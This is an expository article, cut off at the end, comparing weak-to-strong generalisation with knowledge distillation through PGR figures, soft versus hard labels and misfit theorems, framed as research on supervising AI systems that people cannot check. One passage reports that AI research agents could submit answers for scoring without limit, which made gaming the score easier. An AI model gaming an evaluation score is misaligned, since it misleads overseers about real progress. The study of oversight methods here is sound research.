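# Separating weak-to-strong generalisation from knowledge distillation effects

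## Weak-to-strong training, knowledge distillation and the question between them

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable model trained on a less capable model's labels becomes more accurate than the model that produced them, as often happens. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI reported this result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and offered it as a stand-in for the harder problem of people supervising AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. The less capable model, called the weak teacher, takes the place of the human supervisor, and the more capable model is called the strong student.

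The training step looks almost identical to an older technique, knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to match the outputs of a teacher model. Distillation can improve a student for reasons that have little to do with what the student had already learned. The teacher's probabilities contain more detail than a single answer, and training on them also reduces overfitting. So when a strong student outscores its weak teacher, the weak labels may have brought out knowledge the student already had, which is how Burns and colleagues interpret the result. The gain may instead come from distillation itself, in which case it would also appear in a student that had learned much less beforehand. Both effects may also contribute.

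### The weak-to-strong procedure

Burns and colleagues used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They followed three steps for each task.

1. They fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels for half of the dataset. This gave them the weak teacher.
2. They ran the weak teacher on the other half, recorded its predictions, and fine-tuned a larger model on those predictions alone. This gave them the strong student.
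3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels. This gave them the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task when nothing is wrong with its labels.

On the language tasks, they kept related examples, such as two questions about one passage, in the same half, so the teacher did not label questions closely related to ones it had trained on. They also decided when to stop training the student based on its agreement with the teacher's labels on held-out data, not its true accuracy. The student therefore never receives ground-truth labels, and nothing in its training signal shows where the teacher is wrong.

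To compare results across tasks they used a ratio, the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the ICML conference version of the same paper, wrote it out as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{teacher score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{teacher score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if all its labels had been correct. One of their side experiments used images. The weak teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which scored 56.6% on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The student was a simple classifier on top of a network trained on unlabelled images. It scored 60.7% after training on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones. AlexNet's labels therefore let the student close 4.1 points of the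 7.1-point gap between AlexNet's score and the student's score with correct labels, which is a PGR of about 0.58.

A stronger student trained on the same teacher's labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It beat AlexNet by 7.6 points, nearly twice the first student's margin, but its PGR was only 41.5% because its ceiling was so much higher. PGR can therefore fall even as the gain over the teacher grows. When the teacher's score is close to the ceiling, the denominator is small, so a point or two of noise changes the ratio a lot.

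### Knowledge distillation

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, took a large network, or the averaged predictions of several networks, and trained a smaller network to reproduce its output probabilities. A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

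$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. The student then minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities $q$ and its own probabilities $p$,

$$H(q,p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i ,$$

with both computed at the same raised temperature. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1. Where correct labels were available, Hinton and colleagues added a second cross-entropy term for them, and found that it worked best with a considerably lower weight.

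Their case for the method rested on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to wrong answers. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still far larger than the probability it gives to a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities show which classes the teacher treats as similar, information that a single correct label doesn't contain. When the teacher is very confident, the probabilities can be as small as one in a million or one in a billion, so they hardly affect the cross-entropy. Raising the temperature makes them large enough to affect it.

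Hinton and colleagues trained a large teacher network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it made 67 test errors. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained without regularisation (any measure against overfitting) and 74 when its only extra task was to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned about the digit from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

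A speech-recognition experiment bears more directly on the comparison between soft and hard targets. With only 3% of the training data, a network trained on hard targets reached 44.5% accuracy before it began to overfit badly. The same network trained on soft targets reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% achieved with the full dataset. But the targets differed in source as well as format. The hard targets were the dataset's own labels, while the soft targets came from a teacher trained on all of the data. Some of the 12.5-point gain may be due to the format of the labels and some to the other 97% of the data, which influenced the student through the teacher. The experiment shows that soft targets can convey a lot of information, but it did not test how well the student would have done with the same teacher's single best guesses.

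### Soft, hard and sampled labels

Suppose a teacher assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for fox, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The soft label is the full distribution, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A temperature of 2 would flatten it to about (0.47, 0.33, 0.19). The hard label is the most probable class alone, fox, or (1, 0, 0). A sampled label is a single class drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, so it is fox 60% of the time, dog 30% and cat 10%.

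At a temperature of 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the target's. A student that already outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) therefore receives no gradient from the soft label. The hard label still pushes it towards fox, with a gradient of magnitude 0.4 at that point, and would continue to do so until the student was certain. The sampled label pushes it towards fox on most draws and towards dog or cat on the others, and these pushes average to zero. In expectation, the sampled label trains the student towards the same probabilities as the soft label, but with more noise. Comparing soft with sampled labels therefore varies only the noise, whereas comparing soft with hard labels varies the target, because the hard label omits the teacher's uncertainty.

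With two classes, a soft label reduces to one number, because a teacher that gives 0.7 to "yes" must give 0.3 to "no". There is no second wrong answer to compare with the first, so the argument about the garbage truck and the carrot cannot apply in that form. The label still carries the teacher's confidence, which varies from one input to the next. Burns and colleagues converted all of their language datasets to two classes, so any help their students got from soft labels must have come through that one number.

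In work on large language models, "hard-label distillation" is used slightly differently and usually means that the teacher writes whole responses and the student trains on the text. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) gives two practical reasons for this approach: the best teachers are often closed models, and running them throughout the student's training costs too much. The text consists of sampled labels in the sense above if the teacher picks each word at random from its probabilities, and of hard labels if it always picks the most likely word.

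### What plain training achieved

Burns and colleagues got their first results from what they called naive fine-tuning, which trains the student only on the teacher's labels, without an extra loss term such as the confidence loss they tried later. They used 22 language datasets on subjects including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. PGR was above 20% even when the teachers were very weak and the students had many orders of magnitude more compute. It was often above 50% for the largest students.

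Students did much worse at reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train assistants. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were not far apart in compute.

The labels were soft in both settings. On the language tasks, the student trained on the teacher's class probabilities. On reward modelling, the teacher scored both replies, and the label was the difference between the scores, mapped to a number between 0 and 1. Chess puzzles were the exception, with the teacher's single most likely move as the target. Burns and colleagues also found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, which means that when a teacher gives a class a 70% probability, it is correct about 70% of the time. So the best-known figures for weak-to-strong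 generalisation come from students that had access to their teachers' confidence. Soft labels were evidently not sufficient for a large gain, since reward modelling used them and did not show one. These runs don't show whether soft labels were necessary for the gains on language tasks, because none of them repeated a language task with hard labels.

These numbers are no longer the state of the art. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic set up the same problem with small open Qwen models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents, working in parallel for five days on the same task, found methods that reached 0.97. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made it easier to game the score.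 When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

### Five explanations for the gain

Burns and colleagues distinguished their work from distillation because their student was much more capable than its teacher. Earlier researchers had sometimes used students at least as good as their teachers, but those students started from random weights and also saw correct labels. More recent papers make the distinction less clear. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* (2026) uses a weak teacher's softened outputs to speed up the early training of a stronger vision model, then stops using them once the student has caught up. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses distillation and weak-to-strong training within one theory of linear regression, and finds that the weak-to-strong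 student does best partway through training, so stopping early is crucial.

The recent result that is hardest to explain by knowledge recovery alone comes from pretraining. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, using a target that mixed the real next token with a teacher's full distribution over possible next tokens. A teacher of the same size, with the same amount of training and a different random seed, improved the student's accuracy on downstream benchmarks by 1.5% relative to ordinary pretraining. A teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training improved it by 1.3%, although the student's fit to ordinary text got slightly worse. These students had no earlier pretraining from which to recover knowledge.

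A weak teacher's probabilities can evidently help a student with nothing to elicit, but the gains are small, and Lu and Liu picked the best of six mixing weights for each type of evaluation. The weak teacher helped only when it had a low weight relative to the real data, and training on its distribution alone was generally worse than mixing. A student in the procedure of Burns and colleagues has no real data to mix in. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) starts from the opposite premise, that copying a weaker model directly drags a strong student down towards the weaker model's level.

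At least five explanations are in play:

- Elicitation: the student already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to.
- Information in the probabilities: the teacher's confidence says more about an input than its top class does, and the student learns from the surplus.
- Regularisation: soft targets keep the student from fitting its labels too hard, whatever the probabilities happen to contain.
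- Error averaging: the teacher's mistakes are scattered among similar inputs, and a student that has to fit many such inputs with one rule cancels some of them out.
- Exposure to new inputs: the student trains on examples that the teacher never trained on, and so learns about regions where the teacher had little to go on.

Soft labels should beat hard ones whether they work by passing on information from the teacher or by regularising the student, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. Label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into every correct label, helps to distinguish them. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that label smoothing amounts to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability on every input. Such a teacher provides no information, yet label smoothing improves generalisation and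 calibration, according to the research that *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) reviews, so soft labels can help without carrying information. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows that they can also carry it. The teacher in that study had memorised data without any structure to generalise from, and a student of equal capacity, trained on soft labels, got some of the held-out memorised examples right, which regularisation alone could not have achieved.

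*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) calls error averaging "pseudo-label correction" and exposure to new inputs "coverage expansion". In principle, both can work without probabilities, as can elicitation. All five mechanisms could operate in the same training run.

### Why the answer matters

Human supervisors rarely supply calibrated probabilities. In the data behind the reward-modelling experiment, a person compared two replies and their choice was recorded as a 1 or a 0. Burns and colleagues replaced that person with a weak model, which gave the student a number between 0 and 1, a richer signal than the human label. There is some theoretical reason to worry about this substitution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes from them that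 the weak model must be both accurate and well calibrated.

If the students' gains depended on information in the probabilities, then PGR figures from soft labels overstate what human verdicts could achieve. Developers would have to ask people for their confidence, or collect several judgements on each item and use the share of votes as a soft label. A regularising effect would be easier to replace, since label smoothing needs no extra information from the supervisor. Elicitation and error averaging should largely survive the move to single judgements. Elicitation requires the student to have the knowledge already. Averaging requires the supervisors' mistakes to be scattered enough to cancel, so adding more people would not help if they all made the same mistake.

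## Why a student that copies its teacher exactly cannot beat it

A student that gives the same answer as its teacher on every test input also makes all of the teacher's mistakes. Its accuracy equals the teacher's, so its PGR is 0 by definition. This holds for any kind of label, so soft labels can only explain a PGR above 0 if they lead the student to answer differently from the teacher on some inputs.

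With soft labels, the cross-entropy that the student minimises splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities $q$. It measures the teacher's uncertainty, which the student cannot change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities $p$ are from $q$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A student that fits soft labels perfectly therefore picks the same top class as the teacher on every input. Training on hard labels, or on enough sampled labels, leads to the same answers, although the student's confidence may differ. Burns and colleagues point out that naive training on unlimited weak labels should result in this kind of imitation.

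A student gains no advantage over its teacher by matching the teacher's probabilities more closely. Soft labels can explain an advantage only if they affect where the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

Soft labels can help a student correct its teacher, but only if the student cannot copy them exactly. Suppose the right answer to two questions is "yes", and the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 on the first, which it gets wrong, and 0.8 on the second. If the student treats the two questions as equivalent and has to give them the same probability, cross-entropy is lowest at the average of the labels, 0.6, so the student answers "yes" to both and corrects the teacher's mistake. With hard labels, the targets are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and the student is left with a tie. A third question of the same kind that the teacher got right would break the tie by raising the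 average to 0.67. A student trained on the soft labels that could give each question its own probability would settle on 0.4 and 0.8 and repeat the teacher's error.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A student can depart from its teacher in a helpful or a harmful way. It can repair an answer that the teacher got wrong, or spoil one that the teacher got right. Let $a$ be the teacher's accuracy, $b$ the share of the teacher's right answers that the student spoils, and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that the student repairs. Then

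$$\text{student accuracy} = a(1-b) + (1-a)\,r .$$

For example, a teacher might answer 1,000 test questions, each with two possible answers, with 70% accuracy. If its student gets wrong 5% of the questions the teacher got right, and gets right 40% of the questions the teacher got wrong, the counts are as follows.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 665 | 35 | 700 |
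| Teacher wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 785 | 215 | 1,000 |

The student's accuracy is 78.5%. If the strong ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 8.5 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, which is a PGR of 42.5%. Student and teacher agree on the 665 questions that both get right and the 180 that both get wrong, so agreement is 84.5%.

The gain is $(1-a)r - ab$, which is positive only when $r/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. With a 70% teacher, the repair rate has to be more than 2.3 times the spoiling rate. With a 90% teacher, it has to be more than nine times as high, because there are more right answers to spoil. Random disagreement doesn't meet this condition. A student that reversed 15.5% of the 70% teacher's answers at random would disagree with the teacher as often as the student in the table does, but its accuracy would drop to 63.8%. The student in the table does better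 because 77% of its disagreements fall on the teacher's errors, which make up only 30% of the questions.

With two classes, every disagreement between student and teacher is either a repair or a spoiled answer. Total disagreement is repairs plus spoiled answers, and the gain is repairs minus spoiled answers, so the two models' accuracies and their rate of agreement are enough to calculate both. In the example, a disagreement of 15.5 points and a gain of 8.5 points imply 12 points of repairs and 3.5 points of spoiled answers. This doesn't work with more than two classes, because the student can replace one wrong answer with another. A repair also doesn't always require a better model. If the teacher answers "no" too readily, moving its decision threshold would correct some of the same mistakes.

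### How much students copy in practice

Burns and colleagues found that their naively trained students often agreed with the teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right, on the language tasks, chess and reward modelling. A student that copied none of its teacher's mistakes could agree with the teacher only where the teacher was right, so its agreement rate could not exceed the teacher's accuracy. Any excess is therefore a minimum estimate of the errors the student has copied. In the example above, the excess is 14.5 points, and the student copies 18 points of error.

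Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although a larger model should find it easier to fit any set of labels. This was true without early stopping, and the trend was strongest on the inputs where the teacher was wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. In their preliminary experiments with artificial teacher errors, errors that were harder to imitate led to larger gains.

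The student also imitates its teacher more as training goes on. On reward modelling, when the student had been trained with much more compute than the teacher, its true accuracy rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so the fall could not have come from memorising repeated examples, the usual form of overfitting. Burns and colleagues conclude that the student was learning the teacher's errors. When teacher and student were closer in compute, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training.

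To estimate how much this reduces performance, they picked the point in training where each student's true accuracy was highest. They call this cheating because it requires the correct labels, and note that noise in the test scores may slightly inflate the best score. On reward modelling, PGR at that point was about 5 percentage points higher than at the end of training. On the language tasks, it was 15 points higher than at the end of training and 10 points higher than at the stopping point chosen using the weak labels.

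Hard labels keep pushing the student towards certainty, so two students trained for the same number of steps, one on soft labels and one on hard labels, may have reached different stages of imitating the teacher. The stopping point alone could therefore produce a difference of 10 points in PGR.

Students without earlier pretraining can also beat their teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch using only the teacher's next-token distribution as the target. They used models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained teacher and student on different parts of the same web text. Some of the students predicted real text better than their teachers. Unlike Lu and Liu's students, these had no real tokens among their targets. Elicitation cannot explain their advantage, because they had no earlier pretraining to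 draw on.

By the exact-copy argument, such an advantage should be temporary. The training loss is still lowest when the student reproduces its teacher, so a student with enough capacity and enough tokens should end up with the teacher's loss on real text, even if its loss was much lower earlier in training. Busbridge and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that distillation in general cannot achieve a lower loss than ordinary training when both have enough data or compute.

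### The misfit inequality

A student has to disagree with its teacher to beat it. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the size of that disagreement to the student's improvement in regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. The paper calls the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels the misfit, and proves that under certain conditions the student improves on its teacher by at least that amount.

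Let $g$ be the true function, $f_t$ the teacher and $f_s$ the student. The student chooses from a set of functions, which in practice are usually the linear functions of its internal representation of the input. The proof makes three assumptions about this set and the student's choice:

- The set is convex, so that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it.
- The true function $g$ is in the set.
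- The student is the projection of the teacher onto the set, which means that no other function in the set has a smaller average squared distance from the teacher.

Writing $f_t - g$ as $(f_t - f_s) + (f_s - g)$ and squaring gives

$$\mathbb{E}(f_t-g)^2=\mathbb{E}(f_t-f_s)^2+\mathbb{E}(f_s-g)^2+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f_t-f_s)(f_s-g)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. If the last term is not negative, the teacher's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error, which is the result.

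To see that it isn't negative, move the student a small step towards the truth, to $f_\lambda = f_s + \lambda(g-f_s)$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. This new function is a weighted average of $f_s$ and $g$, so it is also in the set. But $f_s$ was already as close to the teacher as any function in the set, so the step can't have reduced the distance:

$$\mathbb{E}(f_t-f_\lambda)^2-\mathbb{E}(f_t-f_s)^2=2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(f_t-f_s)(f_s-g)]+\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}(g-f_s)^2\ \ge 0 .$$

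Dividing by $\lambda$ and letting $\lambda$ shrink to zero removes the second term on the right and leaves the required inequality. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(f_s-g)^2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}(f_t-g)^2-\mathbb{E}(f_s-f_t)^2 .$$

The two questions from earlier fit these conditions. The truth is 1 for both, and the student chooses among functions that give both questions the same value. The teacher's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.20. The student's answer of 0.6 differs from each by 0.2, so the misfit is 0.04. The student's squared error is 0.16, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit (0.20 − 0.04).

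The proof does not restrict the teacher's function, so the same calculation works for hard labels. The targets 0 and 1 have an average squared error of 0.50. The student's answer of 0.5 has a misfit of 0.25 and an error of 0.25. The misfit and the gain are both much larger than with soft labels, yet the student is worse. Rounding the teacher's probabilities increased the error of the targets, and the student removed only part of that increase. A larger misfit therefore does not mean that a type of label is better.

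It matters a great deal that the student's set contains the truth. Suppose the right answers to the two questions were "no" and "yes". The teacher's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 would then both be on the correct side of 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.10. The student would still answer 0.6 to both, for an error of 0.26. The misfit would still be 0.04, but here disagreeing with the teacher would make the student less accurate.

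Charikar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations. They first used eight-layer networks for the students and two-layer networks for the teachers, and the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. The two must be equal for linear functions that include the truth, because the last term in the expansion above is then zero, so the match is more a check on the setup than a discovery. When they swapped the networks, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its teacher. They then restored the original roles but cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250. The pattern stayed reversed, because the eight-layer network had learned a worse representation than the two-layer one. In this theory, a student is strong if its representation is better than its teacher's, whatever its size.

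The real-data experiments were less exact. Charikar and colleagues used small transformers to teach a much larger one to predict properties of molecules. The theorem implies that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. On one dataset, this limit was negative for four of the eight teachers, although a squared error cannot be negative. They concluded that the terms they add to the inequality for finite data and for a truth slightly outside the set were not negligible. The limit was still useful for choosing among students. The student with the lowest limit had the lowest true error on two of the three datasets. On the third, its error was about 5.0, against 3.8 for the best student.

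### From squared error to cross-entropy

Most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, which the squared-error theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes both squared error and KL divergence. The proof again projects the teacher onto a convex set that contains the truth. For cross-entropy, the result is

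$$\mathbb{E}[H(g,f_s)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[H(g,f_t)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(f_s\,\|\,f_t)] .$$

The order of the arguments in the last term matters. The student has to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(f_s\|f_t)$, with its own probabilities first, whereas training on soft labels minimises $\mathrm{KL}(f_t\|f_s)$. The two objectives generally have different solutions. For the two questions above, ordinary training gives a shared probability of 0.60, while the reversed objective gives 0.62. With hard labels of 0 and 1, the reversed divergence is infinite for any shared probability, because the student always gives some weight to a class that the teacher rules out. The theorem therefore requires teacher probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes hard labels, and it doesn't apply to the usual soft-label objective either.

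Convexity is also a problem in classification. The standard final layer is a logistic classifier, and the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju dealt with this by training a weighted mixture of $k$ logistic layers on top of the student's representation, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the method with $k = 100$ on four language datasets, using the smallest GPT-2 model as the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models as students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. As the students got larger, their misfit rose and their test loss fell. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of the discrepancy to the assumption that the student can represent the truth exactly, since even students trained on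 correct labels had a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model, which the student can represent by construction, the gain came closer to the misfit.

The guarantee is about loss, and a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy. A student could become less confident in the teacher's mistakes without correcting any of them. Its loss would then fall, but its PGR would stay at 0.

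Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained a student network on AlexNet's labels for ImageNet. It scored above the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues had reported for the same kind of student. The difference was in how Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the final layer, but they changed both the objective and the number of logistic layers, so the result doesn't show which change helped. It does suggest that the size of the gain depends on the training method as well as on the information in the labels.

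### Averaging over possible teachers

Both theorems assume that the truth is in the student's set of functions, and neither explains why ordinary fine-tuning should produce a projection. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumptions of convexity and a representable truth by treating the teacher as one of many that could have resulted from different training data. Part of a teacher's error is bias, which remains after averaging over all these possible teachers. The rest is variance, which comes from the difference between an individual teacher and the average.

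Different teachers can lead to the same student. In the two-question example, a teacher with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would have produced the same shared answer of 0.6 as the original teacher with 0.4 and 0.8. Xu and colleagues call the average of all the teachers that could have produced a given student the posterior mean teacher, written here as $\bar f_t$. For squared error, they show that

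$$\mathbb{E}(f_s-g)^2\le\mathbb{E}(f_t-g)^2-\mathbb{E}(f_s-f_t)^2+2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f_s-g)^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(f_s-\bar f_t)^2}\,,$$

where the averages now run over possible teachers and students as well as inputs. The last term is zero when the student matches the posterior mean teacher. If the two teachers above are equally likely and are the only possible ones, their average is 0.6 on both questions, the same as the student's answer. The student has then removed all the variance, which is the misfit of 0.04. It keeps the bias of 0.4 on each question, so its squared error is 0.16.

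To show that a student can get close to the posterior mean teacher, Xu and colleagues analysed a simple case. The teacher is a linear function of $d$ inputs whose weights vary randomly with variance $B$. The student has a fixed first layer of random weights and learns only its output weights, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It trains on $n$ labelled examples, with $n < d$. As the student becomes very wide relative to the teacher, and the number of examples and the teacher's size grow in proportion, the extra term goes to zero and the misfit approaches $B(1-n/d)$. The student therefore beats its teacher on average, although it started with no knowledge of the task. The labels leave part of the teacher's function undetermined, and the student doesn't reproduce the teacher's noise in that part. As $n$ approaches $d$, both the misfit and the gain approach zero, in line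 with the exact-copy argument.

This case does not explain the effect of student size in pretrained models. As students get larger in the ridge example, they disagree less with their teacher and the gain falls towards a minimum. But Burns and colleagues, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju, found that larger pretrained students disagreed more. A likely reason is that larger pretrained models also bring better representations to the task, while the ridge student always starts from random features. Xu and colleagues have not proved that the extra term vanishes under cross-entropy, though they expect a similar result.

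Their experiments with pretrained models also allow other explanations. They fine-tuned several copies of a teacher on separate parts of a product-review dataset, then trained students on either one teacher's labels or the combined predictions of all the teachers. Combining the teachers lowered the students' test loss, mainly by reducing variance, as the theory predicts. But most of the students' loss came from bias, and larger students did better mainly because their bias was lower. Cancelling out chance differences between teachers would not reduce an error that all the teachers share, so some other mechanism must explain the larger students' improvement.

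### Why disagreement does not reveal its source

The theorems relate the size of the gain to the size of the disagreement, whatever caused it. In the two-question example, a student may give both questions the probability 0.6 because pretraining taught it that they ask the same thing. A small model may do the same because it cannot distinguish the questions, and a heavily regularised model may do so because the penalty for separate answers is too high. In all three cases, the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit is 0.04 and the student's error is 0.16.

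Charikar and colleagues interpret a large misfit as a sign that the weak teacher has elicited what the strong model already knows. However, their proof assumes a suitable representation and would apply equally to one designed by hand. The ridge example of Xu and colleagues produces a gain without any pretrained knowledge. Neither result rules out the other mechanism, and a real student may benefit from both. Separating them requires changing the student's pretraining while keeping the teacher's labels fixed, or changing the labels while keeping the student fixed, then comparing which of the teacher's errors the student corrects.

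## What soft labels tell a student beyond the predicted class

A soft label differs from a hard one in several ways, and each could help the student for a different reason. Replacing soft labels with hard ones while keeping the student fixed is therefore not a simple test of whether a gain depends on the teacher's probabilities. The differences all appear in the cross-entropy gradient at each logit, which is the student's probability minus the target's.

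### Four effects in one gradient

Suppose a teacher labels a photograph 0.6 fox, 0.3 dog and 0.1 cat, and the student still gives each class a probability of one third. The hard label "fox" produces logit gradients of −0.67 for fox and 0.33 for each of the other two. The soft label produces −0.27 for fox, 0.03 for dog and 0.23 for cat. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so both labels raise the fox logit, but the soft label raises it less than half as much. The soft label also lowers the cat logit much more than the dog logit.

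The push towards fox is weaker because the teacher is less confident. Across a dataset, examples on which the teacher is less confident influence the student less. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) compared this effect to multiplying each example's hard-label gradient by the teacher's confidence. The resemblance is only partial, because a hard label with a weight of 0.6 still pushes the student towards certainty, just more slowly, whereas a soft label of 0.6 stops pushing once the student's predicted probability reaches 0.6.

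If a teacher assigns more probability to "dog" than to "cat" for a photograph of a fox, the student can learn from that single photograph that the teacher treats foxes as more similar to dogs than to cats. Hinton and colleagues emphasised this information about class similarity.

Soft labels also reduce the variance of the gradient. If the student trained on sampled labels, the gradient for fox would be −0.67 on 60% of draws and 0.33 on the other 40%. The average is −0.27, the same as with the soft label, but the individual draws have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) reviews theoretical work that attributes distillation's success to this reduction in noise. In that theory, the ideal target is the true probability of each class, and an ordinary dataset label is one random draw from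 it. The argument doesn't apply to training on the teacher's most probable class, because that label is the same every time and so has no sampling noise.

The last effect is smoothing. With two classes, a student that matches a target of 0.9 needs a gap between its logits of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A target of 0.99 needs a gap of about 4.6, and a target of 1 needs an infinite gap, so training on hard labels favours ever larger weights. Giving the labelled class a probability below 1 prevents this, even if that probability is the same for every input.

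### One number when there are two classes

Class similarity cannot explain any gain from soft labels on two-class tasks, such as the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, because a soft label there is a single number. Confidence weighting, lower variance and smoothing could still explain a gain.

Soft labels can help a student considerably even without information about which classes are similar. Mandal and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit from MNIST was greater than 4. The teacher had 512 neurons in its hidden layer and scored 98.34%. A student with four neurons scored 88.84% when trained on the true labels and 95.62% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. With eight neurons, the difference shrank to less than a point, from 95.77% with true labels to 96.58% with soft ones. The difference also shrank when the task was made easier by removing the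 digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The four-neuron student then scored 93.04% with true labels and 95.83% with soft ones.

Their theory concerns how many neurons a student needs. It describes a network with one hidden layer, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the two classes separate in the features of an infinitely wide network of the same kind. To bring the average error on the training data below $\epsilon$, it is enough to have a number of neurons on the order of

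$$\frac{1}{\gamma^{2}\epsilon}\ \text{with soft labels}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\gamma^{4}}\ \text{with hard labels,}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, these expressions give 2,000 and 10,000. For easier data with $\gamma = 0.5$, they give 80 and 16, so soft labels lose their advantage. The reason is close to the smoothing effect. The soft targets in the proof correspond to small, finite logits, which the student can reach by moving its weights a short way from where they started. The hard-label proof lets the weights move further, by a distance that grows as $\gamma$ shrinks.

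Both expressions are upper bounds on the number of neurons needed, and a better proof might show that hard labels need fewer. The result explains why soft labels are easier for a small student to fit. The theory assumes that the teacher puts every training example on the correct side of 0.5, so it doesn't cover a student whose labels are often wrong.

### Ten inputs the student cannot tell apart

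The teacher's confidence can affect what a student learns when some of the teacher's answers are wrong. Suppose a student cannot distinguish ten inputs, all truly positive, and so has to give them the same probability. As before, cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is the average of the teacher's labels.

In one version, all ten inputs are positive. The teacher gives the positive class a probability of 0.45 on six of them, so it is narrowly wrong, and 0.95 on the other four, where it is confidently right. The average soft label is (6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.95)/10 = 0.65, so the student correctly answers "positive" to all ten. If the labels are instead the teacher's most probable classes, six are 0 and four are 1, so the average is 0.4 and the student gets all ten wrong.

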